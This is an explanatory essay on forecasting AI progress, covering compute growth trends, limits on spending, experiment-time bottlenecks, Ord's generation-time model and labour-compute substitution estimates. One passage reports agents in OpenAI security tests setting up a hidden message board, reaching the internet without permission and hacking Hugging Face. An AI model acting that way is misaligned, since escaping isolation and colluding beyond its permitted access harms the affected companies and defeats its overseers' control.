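OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", showed many people for the first time how fast training compute was growing. It estimated the compute used to train individual well-known systems and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase in all. Training compute had doubled about every two years between 1959 and 2012, growing by roughly eight orders of magnitude in 53 years, and then grew by another five and a half in the next six years.

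Most of the increase came from researchers running more chips in parallel and companies paying for them. Better chips accounted for a smaller part. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years and urged people to start preparing for much more capable systems.

OpenAI also listed important results that needed little compute. The original transformer experiments used about 1/20,000 as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program also from 2017. A curve of the largest training runs therefore leaves out some of the ideas that later mattered most.

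Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long anyone could pay for the growth in AI compute. Compute for the largest experiment was rising tenfold a year, while the price of computing took 4 to 12 years to fall tenfold, so the experiment's cost was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. A large technology company might pay up to $20 billion, 2,000 times as much, a limit the trend would reach in about four years. The American government might pay $200 billion, or 1 per cent of GDP, roughly the share it spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. The trend would reach that limit in five or six years. Much cheaper special-purpose chips could extend the trend to ten years at most.

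In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel argued that fast growth in compute was, if anything, a reason to expect human-level AI later. People had already seen how much AI improved between 2012 and 2018. If that improvement had taken far more compute than they realised, each increase in compute had produced less progress than they thought. Such fast growth was also less likely to last.

Suppose AI improved by 18 points on some scale over those six years. Someone who assumed that compute was following Moore's law would count three doublings and conclude that each added six points. Compute actually doubled about 18 times, so each doubling added about one point. If compute growth then slowed to the Moore's law rate, progress would drop from three points a year to half a point.

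Garfinkel noted that people usually read rising inputs this way in other fields. Drug companies, for example, worry that they spend more and more on research without finding new drugs any faster. He allowed one exception. If someone can estimate the compute needed for human-level AI without relying on recent progress, for instance from the brain, then faster growth means reaching that amount sooner. He doubted that anyone could make every step of that argument convincing. So this disagreement is partly about whether to use the brain or the abilities of current AI systems to judge how far away human-level AI is.

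### What happened next

The trend broke almost at once. *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found that compute for the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Companies therefore stopped following the trend well before costs reached Carey's limit of $20 billion, which he had warned was an upper bound.

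Growth then resumed at a slower rate. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2017, and the largest training runs of 2026 use roughly 10²⁷, about 6,000 times as much. Compute therefore grew about 2.6-fold a year on average. At the pace OpenAI measured, it would have grown more than 3 billion-fold over those nine years.

Garfinkel was right that compute wouldn't keep growing as fast as it did from 2012 to 2018, but the disappointing progress he expected to follow never came. AlphaGo Zero could play one board game, but nine years later, even though compute has grown much more slowly, AI systems write software and prove theorems. His prediction relied on the assumption that each increase in compute would keep improving AI about as much as it had before 2018. Researchers then moved to transformers trained on huge amounts of text, which gained much more general ability from each increase.

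### Exponential input and steady gains

A milder version of Garfinkel's worry may still be right if each tenfold increase in compute produces only the same gain, so that AI improves at a steady pace only while compute grows exponentially. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) gives two reasons to expect this. One is a theoretical argument that some kinds of intelligence need exponentially more resources for each equal step on a scale like IQ. The other is that across animal species, scores on IQ-like tests rise with the logarithm of brain size.

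Recent data roughly fit the pattern. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests. Since late 2024, when companies began training models to reason through problems at length, the best score has risen linearly, by about 14 points a year. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If compute caused all of this improvement, a tenfold increase would add about 20 points.

But compute can't explain all of the improvement. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown at a single rate since 2020, yet models without the new reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. Reasoning training more than doubled the rate of improvement, though it also makes models use more compute whenever they answer a question.

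Whether gains look steady also depends on the scale. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has grown exponentially over the same years that the index rose in a straight line. A fixed gain in points may matter more at the top of the index, where it might let a model do a month of someone's work instead of a week. The index's straight line is therefore weak evidence that the practical benefits of compute are running out.

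### How long can the growth last?

Spending on training runs is growing about 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.49 times as much performance each year. Multiplying the two gives the fivefold annual growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth comes from spending more money, so fivefold growth can't continue for long after spending levels off.

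Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that yearly investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a projection of over $1 trillion for 2027. If recent trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, roughly the power used by 9 million American homes.

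Revenue has helped pay for this. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's revenue was running at over $40 billion a year by August 2026, up from $13 billion twelve months earlier. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, growing fourfold a year. Three more years of growth at that rate would take Anthropic's compute spending from about $40 billion a year to $2.6 trillion.

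So far OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. At the end of 2025 they used about 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. After that they can't grow much faster than the total. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require investment to more than double every year. Even if it only doubled, investment of $1 trillion in 2027 would reach $8 trillion in 2030. No economy could support that for long unless AI had already made it grow much faster. Growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has also slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since.

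Larger investments also take longer to complete. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can rent a small number of chips almost immediately and buy up to $1 billion worth in about six months. A very large data centre with its own power plant takes two to three years, and a new factory for the most advanced chips takes four to five. These delays slow the growth of spending because investors like to see what one generation of AI can do before paying for the next. If they are willing to spend ten times as much after each success, spending can grow tenfold a year with a one-year wait, but only about 2.2-fold a year with a three-year wait.

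Hardware growth seems likely to slow markedly around 2030 unless AI has transformed the economy by then. The exact date is uncertain because more efficient chips, or AI that pays for itself quickly enough, could extend the growth, and a fall in investment could end it sooner.

### What a slowdown would do to the forecasts

If training compute is the constraint, a slowdown in its growth would lower the yearly chance of reaching human-level AI under the flat prior. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year for four years, to the end of 2030, and then only as fast as chips improve, at 1.49-fold a year. The four fast years cover 2.8 of the 12 orders of magnitude, which gives a 23 per cent chance of human-level AI by the end of 2030. The next ten years add only 14 percentage points.

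*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a more detailed model based on METR's measurements. In it, a model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, and algorithms improve only through compute used for experiments. Slower growth in compute therefore slows progress in two ways, because both training runs and the experiments that find better algorithms grow more slowly. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too.

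They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 per cent success rate, the delay is seven years. To check the theory, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as expected, with some levelling off among the largest models. They didn't consider evidence from two families decisive.

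The delays shrink if research labour also improves algorithms, as in the version in their appendix. Suppose, with invented weights, that labour and experiment compute matter equally for algorithms, and that algorithms and training compute have been contributing equally to progress. If compute growth halves while labour keeps growing as before, progress falls to 63 per cent of its old rate instead of 50 per cent. AI systems that do research could make labour grow much faster than before.

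Time horizons already appear to be growing faster than the simple version of the model predicts. Whitfill and colleagues started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months. In November 2026 METR reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, though compute growth hadn't sped up to match. METR had moved to harder tasks, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, at the newer rate, the time horizon of the best public models would grow from 27 hours to about 167 hours, a working month, before the end of 2027. That is earlier than the projected slowdown begins.

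If experiments are the constraint, slower hardware growth should matter less. Researchers could keep learning from experiments on the machines they had, and full-size experiments would stop getting more expensive every year. A company that kept its largest training run and its yearly budget constant could afford about seven times as many full-size experiments after five years, just because chips would be cheaper.

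## How much does the time experiments take slow progress?

People who think slow iteration is the real limit on AI start with serial time. When each experiment depends on the results of the last, researchers have to wait for those results no matter how many chips they have. Some flaws also appear only in a finished system, and some answers have to come from patients, customers or factories, which faster computers don't speed up.

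AI systems that do research also depend on earlier results. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), AI agents tested ways of choosing training data for a coding model. One of their plans combined three earlier findings: the examples were too repetitive, shortening them hadn't helped, and another AI's ratings of them were uninformative. The agents therefore used a fixed rule to reduce repetition while keeping the length about the same. With three tries per problem, the model's success rate rose by about 3 percentage points to 48 per cent. The agents could hardly have designed this plan before they had those findings, but they could perhaps have run some of the earlier experiments in parallel.

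*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that showed up only in a working system. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents security tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers can worry about such behaviour in advance, but they have to train a model before they can observe it.

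### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a broader version of the argument in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagined that an AI smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, asked what would happen the next day, and answered "not much".

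To stop people ageing, for example, an AI would have to find out how cells age. It couldn't do that by reading every existing paper, because nobody has collected enough of the right data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. A simulation can run quickly, but checking it against the real process takes as long as that process does.

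Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science, and he thought human-level AI was possible. His essay is about what happens after human-level AI is reached, and his examples come from biology and physics. His argument is weaker for AI research than for medicine because AI researchers study programs, and a faster chip can shorten a training run but can't speed up a cell culture.

The time experiments take is a stronger constraint for some of the skills a human-level AI would need. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can quickly test a change to AI software, whereas progress in biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback. The same is probably true of running a company or planning a long research project, where it may take a year to learn whether a decision was right.

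The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports a theoretical argument that language models can't keep improving without limit by training on their own output. They would also need either a continuing supply of outside information or a way to build symbolic models. This supports Kelly's claim that thinking isn't enough, but not his claim that whatever else is needed must be slow, since a computer can check a proof or test a program in seconds.

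### Loosemore and Goertzel's reply

The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel discussed slow experiments in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), in response to Anders Sandberg's list of possible bottlenecks. They used "intelligence explosion" to mean AI going from human level to doing research 100 or 1,000 times as fast as people do.

They agreed that some experiments may take a fixed amount of time, like pregnancy, which nine women can't finish in one month. But they thought the length of an experiment often depends on how clever the experimenter is. Someone studying how chips form might wait for a silicon crystal to grow, while a smarter researcher might get the same information from a set of tiny, quick experiments.

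Loosemore and Goertzel's main argument was that if laboratories are short of scientists, it would be a strange coincidence if their experiments were also already as fast as physics allows. Companies complain that good scientists are rare and expensive, not that physical processes are too slow. With twice as many scientists, some would surely find faster ways to experiment. Loosemore and Goertzel concluded that the limit on experimental speed must lie beyond current speeds, and that researchers can't yet tell where it is.

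This is a good reason to think experiments could go faster, but it doesn't show how much faster. A laboratory might be able to halve the length of its experiments but not shorten them further, and an explosion of the kind they describe would need a far larger speedup. We would also expect complaints about staff costs as long as researchers are scarce. When Forethought asked people at AI companies to imagine having a huge supply of fast digital colleagues, most of them said the next limit would be how long experiments take to run.

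Loosemore and Goertzel wrote that a thousand years of science might arrive in one year, provided that the speed of physical experiments didn't become a significant factor. In a comment published with the 2012 version of their article, the futurist Peter Bishop complained that they never said how fast an intelligence explosion has to be. He noted that the only known case of one intelligent species creating another intelligence, humans building AI, would have taken about 50,000 years. That case isn't much of a guide, since humans had no computers for nearly all of that time.

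They also suggested that an AI could move to faster hardware without changing its software. In AI research, faster chips speed up both the thinking and the experiments, so this would help more than it would in biology. But new hardware takes time to build. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the wait for more, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to about 2035.

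### A ten-day research cycle

Suppose one round of research takes ten days, with four spent thinking and coding and six spent waiting for the experiment to run. If AI makes the thinking and coding 100 times faster, they take about an hour and the round takes 6.04 days, which is only about 1.7 times faster. Even if thinking and coding took no time, the round would still take six days.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

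speed-up = 1/(1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the work that gets faster, and S is how many times faster that work gets. With f at 0.4 and S at 100, the whole job gets 1.66 times faster. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies the same formula to science and finds that making 40 per cent of the work 90 times faster makes the whole job 65.5 per cent faster.

Other changes to the laboratory have quite different effects:

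| Change | Length of a round | Rounds completed, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | 1 |
| Thinking and coding 100 times faster | 6.04 days | 1.7 times |
| Chips twice as fast | 7 days | 1.4 times |
| Both of these | 3.04 days | 3.3 times |
| Trials a tenth as long | 4.6 days | 2.2 times |
| Trials a tenth as long, thinking and coding 100 times faster | 0.64 days | 16 times |
| Ten trials at once, thinking and coding 100 times faster | 6.04 days | 1.7 times, with ten results each |

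Fast thinking helps much more when trials are short. Shortening the trials alone roughly doubles the number of rounds, and fast thinking alone nearly doubles it, but doing both multiplies it by 16.

If one trial in ten works, as in the toy laboratory, running ten at once raises a round's chance of success from 10 to 65 per cent, though the round takes just as long. Together with the faster thinking, this makes the project move at about 11 times its original speed. Running 100 trials at once raises that only to about 17 times, because nearly every round then succeeds.

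A laboratory can also start the next trials before the current one ends. If a trial can only succeed or fail, researchers can run it alongside both possible follow-ups, using three trials to complete two rounds in the time of one. Completing ten rounds in that time would take 1,023 trials. More chips can therefore save time, but each extra round needs twice as many trials as the one before. This method also fails whenever a result suggests something nobody had thought of.

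The split between four days and six is invented, and real projects vary. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that the slowest parts of ordinary research are surveying the literature, rebuilding earlier methods and processing data, and that AI agents do all of these well. If such work took eight of the ten days, making it 100 times faster would speed up the round almost fivefold, and nearly all the remaining time would be spent waiting.

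Some of the delay comes from steps other than running the experiment. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) divides the time for each trial into running it, evaluating the result, queueing and logging. In one test, each trial had a budget of ten minutes, but a single AI agent completed 2.26 trials an hour, or one every 27 minutes. More than half the time therefore seems to have been spent on the other steps, which better software could probably shorten.

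AI agents sometimes choose smaller trials without being told to. *AutoSFT* (2026) describes an agent that had ten hours to find good data for training a language model further. It used more data in each of the first four rounds, reaching 264,000 examples, and then less in every later round, ending at 69,000. Once it had a model good enough to keep, it used its remaining time for more trials instead of larger ones. When its goal was to reach particular test scores, it kept the trials large.

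### How long do large training runs take?

Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In July 2025 Epoch AI studied 38 of the largest language models released since 2020 and found that training times had grown about 1.4-fold a year. It expected this growth to stop around 2027, because very long runs miss out on better chips and methods.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have by a certain date. It can start training early, or wait for better chips and methods and train for less time. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of g each year, a run that lasts T years and ends on that date gives effective compute in proportion to

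T × g^(−T)

The first part grows as the run gets longer. The second part shrinks, because a longer run has to start with older chips and methods. The product is largest when the run lasts T = 1/ln(g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI assumed that each year methods improve threefold and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing, so g is about 4.05. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate. Epoch AI gave a plausible range of 6 to 14 months.

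At 1.4-fold growth, training runs would reach this length in May 2027, though Epoch AI thought it could happen anytime between August 2025 and September 2029. Longer runs had accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, companies will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in training compute.

The calculation also implies that companies should shorten their training runs when progress speeds up. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho now guesses, the best length for a run falls to about 4.6 months. Chan and colleagues estimate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months of AI taking over all AI research, if nothing else held it back. If methods improved ten times as fast as Epoch AI assumed, the best length would be about one month. A three-month run would end with methods that were two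 and a half years out of date, measured at today's pace of progress.

The length of a training run is partly a choice, and companies can wait months for one to finish only because methods improve slowly enough. Shortening a run from 8.6 months to one month on the same chips would cut its compute to about an eighth. But if methods improved ten times as fast, they would make up for that loss in roughly ten weeks.

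Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough note, estimates how much retraining would delay a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software and progress accelerates without new hardware. Its central guess is that, without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If each new model must be retrained, training must also become twice as fast for the pace to double. A developer can achieve this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time. The pace then doubles after about six efficiency doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

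A second model in the same note gives a much longer delay. It assumes that progress suddenly becomes ten times faster while training still takes 100 days. In one version, software takes about 16 months to reach the point where the equations break down, compared with 5 months without retraining. If training initially takes 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the time instead of tripling it. The two models differ mainly in whether companies have already shortened their training runs by the time AI takes over the research. Since the same forces that speed up progress also make long runs less attractive, I expect the shorter delay to be closer to the truth if automation is gradual.

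### Can a million researchers work at once?

If each round takes a while, a company might hope to make up for it with more researchers. Trammell argues that standard models of economic growth are too optimistic about this. They assume that doubling the research effort always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however much effort there already is. With enough engineers, his robot factory could then double its productivity in ten minutes. He adds a limit:

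effective research = the smaller of research inputs and parallelisation technology

Parallelisation technology is anything that lets researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results, such as a factory simulator or software for managing teams of AI agents. If today's tools let at most 10,000 researchers work usefully on a problem, another million would add nothing until the tools improved.

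Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more, because the tools improved quickly enough. AI could change that, since Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company already has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than current systems.

What happens next in Trammell's model depends on how fast the tools improve:

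| Improvement in parallelisation technology | Effect of automating AI research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the growth in effective research inputs | Progress accelerates as in the standard models |
| Slower than research inputs, but faster than the technology under development | Progress still accelerates, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

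AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records immediately, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Existing research systems combine parallel work with waiting. *Colombo* (2026), which works on problems in optimisation theory, assigns a batch of subproblems to separate agents working in parallel. The agents report at different times, but the system revises its overall programme only after combining the evidence from the whole batch.

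Trammell doesn't estimate how fast parallelisation technology is improving, and he says hardly anyone has studied it. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. This would show the group size at which extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. Without such measurements, his model gives a reason to doubt forecasts of runaway progress, but no estimate of the delay.

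### Ord's generation time

The philosopher Toby Ord studied the length of each round instead of the number of researchers in it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this length the generation time: how long it takes for an improvement in AI to feed back into the next improvement. Many earlier models leave it out and use an equation like this:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

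A is a measure of AI capability, and k and r are constants. If r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Forecasters use the equation to approximate a period of very fast growth, and don't expect anything to become infinite. Ord is concerned that in the equation each improvement immediately speeds up further progress, when in practice somebody has to design, train and start using each new system first.

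He therefore counts progress in rounds. He proves that a singularity requires the lengths of all future rounds to add up to a finite time, and capability to eventually pass every fixed level. For example, if rounds last a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into one year, so even a small fixed gain in each would produce a singularity. But rounds of one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on add up to more than any finite time, so they can't produce a singularity however large the gain in each round.

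Ord illustrates this with a scenario that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. In the scenario, AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They run on those computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, with a singularity after four years.

Now suppose that every round takes at least three months. The first four doublings still take 3.75 years and make computers 16 times as fast. After that, speed doubles four times a year, so it grows 16-fold annually. A minimum round length rules out a singularity, but growth can still be extremely fast. With a one-month minimum, it would eventually reach 4,096-fold a year.

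The minimum length of each round of improvement depends on what the AI is improving. Ord gives a range from seconds for redesigning the software around a model, to months for better pretraining, to decades for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips. The fastest rounds change only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly. He thinks progress could accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

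*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes a delay before better AI makes research more productive. Neither model comes with measurements of that delay. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

AI can reach human level without a singularity if there are enough rounds. Ten more rounds of three months each would take two and a half years, and 40 would take ten years. We can't get the number of rounds needed from Ord's model, so we can't tell from a minimum round length alone whether human-level AI is near or far.

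### Ways round the wait

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, name months-long training as one of the main obstacles to rapid progress, but think there may be ways around it. One is to improve an existing model without repeating its original training, by training it further, giving it better tools or making it cheaper to run.

Improving existing models has worked well recently. Training them to reason at length more than doubled the yearly rise in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, but one large gain doesn't show that developers can keep finding others in the same model. Ord doubts that an AI could improve very far by rewriting only the software around its model. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such methods can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes hold back AI progress overall.

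Developers can also save time by predicting the results of large runs from small ones. If a company wants to make ten changes to its training method, each depending on the last, testing every change in a 90-day run would take 900 days. Testing each in a one-day run, then combining them all in one 90-day run, would take 100 days. If the large run revealed a fault and the company had to repeat it, the total would be 190 days. Small trials can therefore save a lot of time even if they are sometimes misleading.

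Chan and colleagues cite Kaplan's and Hoffmann's work on model size and training text as evidence that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs. But Kaplan's advice was wrong, partly because some of the experiments were too small, and it went uncorrected for two years. The transformer is a more encouraging case, because researchers running small trials would still have picked it over the LSTM.

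An idea that helps only at large scale is harder to find this way. Better forecasting methods might find more of these ideas, and AI researchers could help develop them. But to learn which forecasts to trust, they would have to wait for large runs to finish and compare the forecasts with the results.

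## Can more research effort make up for a shortage of computing power?

A laboratory that is short of chips can try to learn more from each experiment by thinking longer about which ideas to test, designing smaller experiments, or stopping runs as soon as they look hopeless. AI systems that do research could supply far more of this thinking than human staff ever have. How much that would help depends on how easily research labour can replace compute.

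### A formula for trading researchers against chips

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. They often use a production function in which the elasticity stays the same however much of each input there is:

R = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research output, the amount of useful research done in, say, a month. K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. For simplicity, all three are measured relative to today, so each equals 1 now. γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1, and the weight on labour is 1 − γ. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, and ρ (rho) is σ converted into the form used in the exponents.

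Suppose the two weights are equal and σ is 0.5. Then ρ is −1, and the formula becomes

R = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L)

If compute stays at 1, doubling labour raises output to 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or 1.33. Ten times the labour raises it to 1.82. Even unlimited labour would only double the pace of research, because the second term would fall to zero and output would approach 1/0.5, or 2. Output has a ceiling like this whenever σ is below 1.

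If σ is 2, the formula becomes R = (0.5√K + 0.5√L)², which has no ceiling. But it also implies that today's researchers would produce a quarter of today's output with no compute at all, which seems too high for a field in which people learn mostly from trial runs.

When the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, the formula reduces to R = K^γ × L^(1 − γ). Extra labour then always raises output, but doubling labour less than doubles output.

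| Research labour, with compute fixed | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

The three columns barely differ after one doubling, so a laboratory that had doubled its staff could hardly tell which one applied to it. They differ greatly in the last row, which shows roughly the increase that automation might bring. Chan and colleagues reached their figure of at least millions of AI researchers by estimating that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. AI models use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The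 estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected figures for DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research they want to do. In that case,

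ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + a constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, a company will buy about three times as much compute per researcher. If σ is 2.58, it will buy about 380 times as much.

When Whitfill and Wu counted compute directly, they got 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

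They then tried a version based on near-frontier experiments, trial runs close in size to the largest models of their day. The number a company can afford is

E = x × K/T

where T is the compute it uses for training. If research compute equals training compute, it pays for one full-size experiment. The factor x allows for learning from smaller ones. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments grows too.

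A hypothetical company shows how the same purchases can support either answer. Over several years, its wages and staff numbers stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and its training compute and research compute both grow 1,000-fold. If we measure research input in compute, the price fell to a tenth and the company bought 1,000 times as much, so σ is 3. If we measure it in full-size experiments, each one needs 1,000 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much. The company still runs as many per researcher as before despite the higher price, so it seems to have no substitute for them, and σ is 0.

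The data are too rough to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. If the true ratio stayed constant, getting its size wrong would not affect the results, but if it changed, both estimates could be off. Assuming a constant ratio is a particular problem for the second estimate because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. Whitfill and Wu say that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason.

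The other figures are also uncertain. The staff counts include people who don't do research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips some companies were using. Companies also had reasons to buy more compute that were unrelated to its price, such as the success of larger models. With so few observations, it is hard to separate the effect of price from these other causes.

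Which version is right depends on whether small trials predict large ones. The first, which counts compute, is right if researchers can learn what they need from trials of a fixed size, and the second, which counts near-frontier experiments, is right if useful trials have to grow along with the largest models. Some algorithms show their full value only at large scale, which favours the second version, but researchers still choose many of their methods based on small runs.

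Whitfill and Wu also treat x as constant in both versions, which leaves out the most direct way for labour to replace compute. If researchers found a better way to predict the results of large runs, they could use trials a tenth of the previous size and run ten times as many on the same chips. If AIs are much better than human researchers at making such predictions, estimates based on past purchases by human-run companies could understate how useful labour will be.

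### Ceilings borrowed from factories

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that research effort can make up for only a small part of a shortage of computing power. They used an estimate from American manufacturing, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. If the elasticity in AI research were this low, they argued, software-only acceleration would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. They acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research.

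Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first calculated the maximum speed-up in software progress from unlimited AI labour with fixed compute, which is γ^(1/ρ) when σ is below 1. The middle column below uses his equal weights for labour and compute. The elasticities he had seen for the wider economy ranged from about 0.45 to 0.87.

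| Elasticity (σ) | Highest speed, equal weights | Highest speed, two-thirds weight on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's | 1.5 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times | 15 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The last column uses a weight from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. If a company divides its money sensibly, the weight on compute should equal compute's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill estimated this share from OpenAI's 2024 budget. Research compute was $1 billion and salaries were $700 million, which puts compute at 59 per cent. After adjusting for stock given to staff, non-research employees and other research costs, they got about 75 per cent, and they chose roughly two thirds as a middle value. Using this weight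 lowers Davidson's ceilings a lot, especially for elasticities close to 1.

Davidson thought that a ceiling on research speed below ten times today's was implausible, and that even one below 30 times was rather unlikely, so he put σ for AI research between about 0.83 and 1. He had talked to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as improving every part of the software, designing better experiments and stopping bad ones early. A washing-machine factory has few equivalent options, which is a good reason not to use its elasticity for AI research. But Davidson's lower limit on σ comes from a judgement about how fast research could go, which is what the formula was supposed to calculate.

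His objections to the borrowed numbers are stronger. Economists usually estimate elasticities from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two. The first table shows that we can learn little about a ten-thousandfold increase from such a narrow range. Economists also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of the median.

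Estimated elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms gradually reorganise to use whatever they have most of. A factory may take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could also favour kinds of progress that need few large experiments, such as better software around an existing model, and only one such route would have to work. But a route that needs little compute may run out of improvements sooner.

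Davidson also disputes that fixed compute means a fixed number of experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many trials of models with a given level of ability. Whitfill and Wu would reply that better algorithms also make the largest training runs more powerful, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson's argument is stronger for human-level AI, because the target is a fixed level of ability and a full-size trial at that level needs less compute every time the algorithms improve. This does not hold for a company that always wants to stay a certain distance ahead of its own best model, since its target rises as the algorithms improve.

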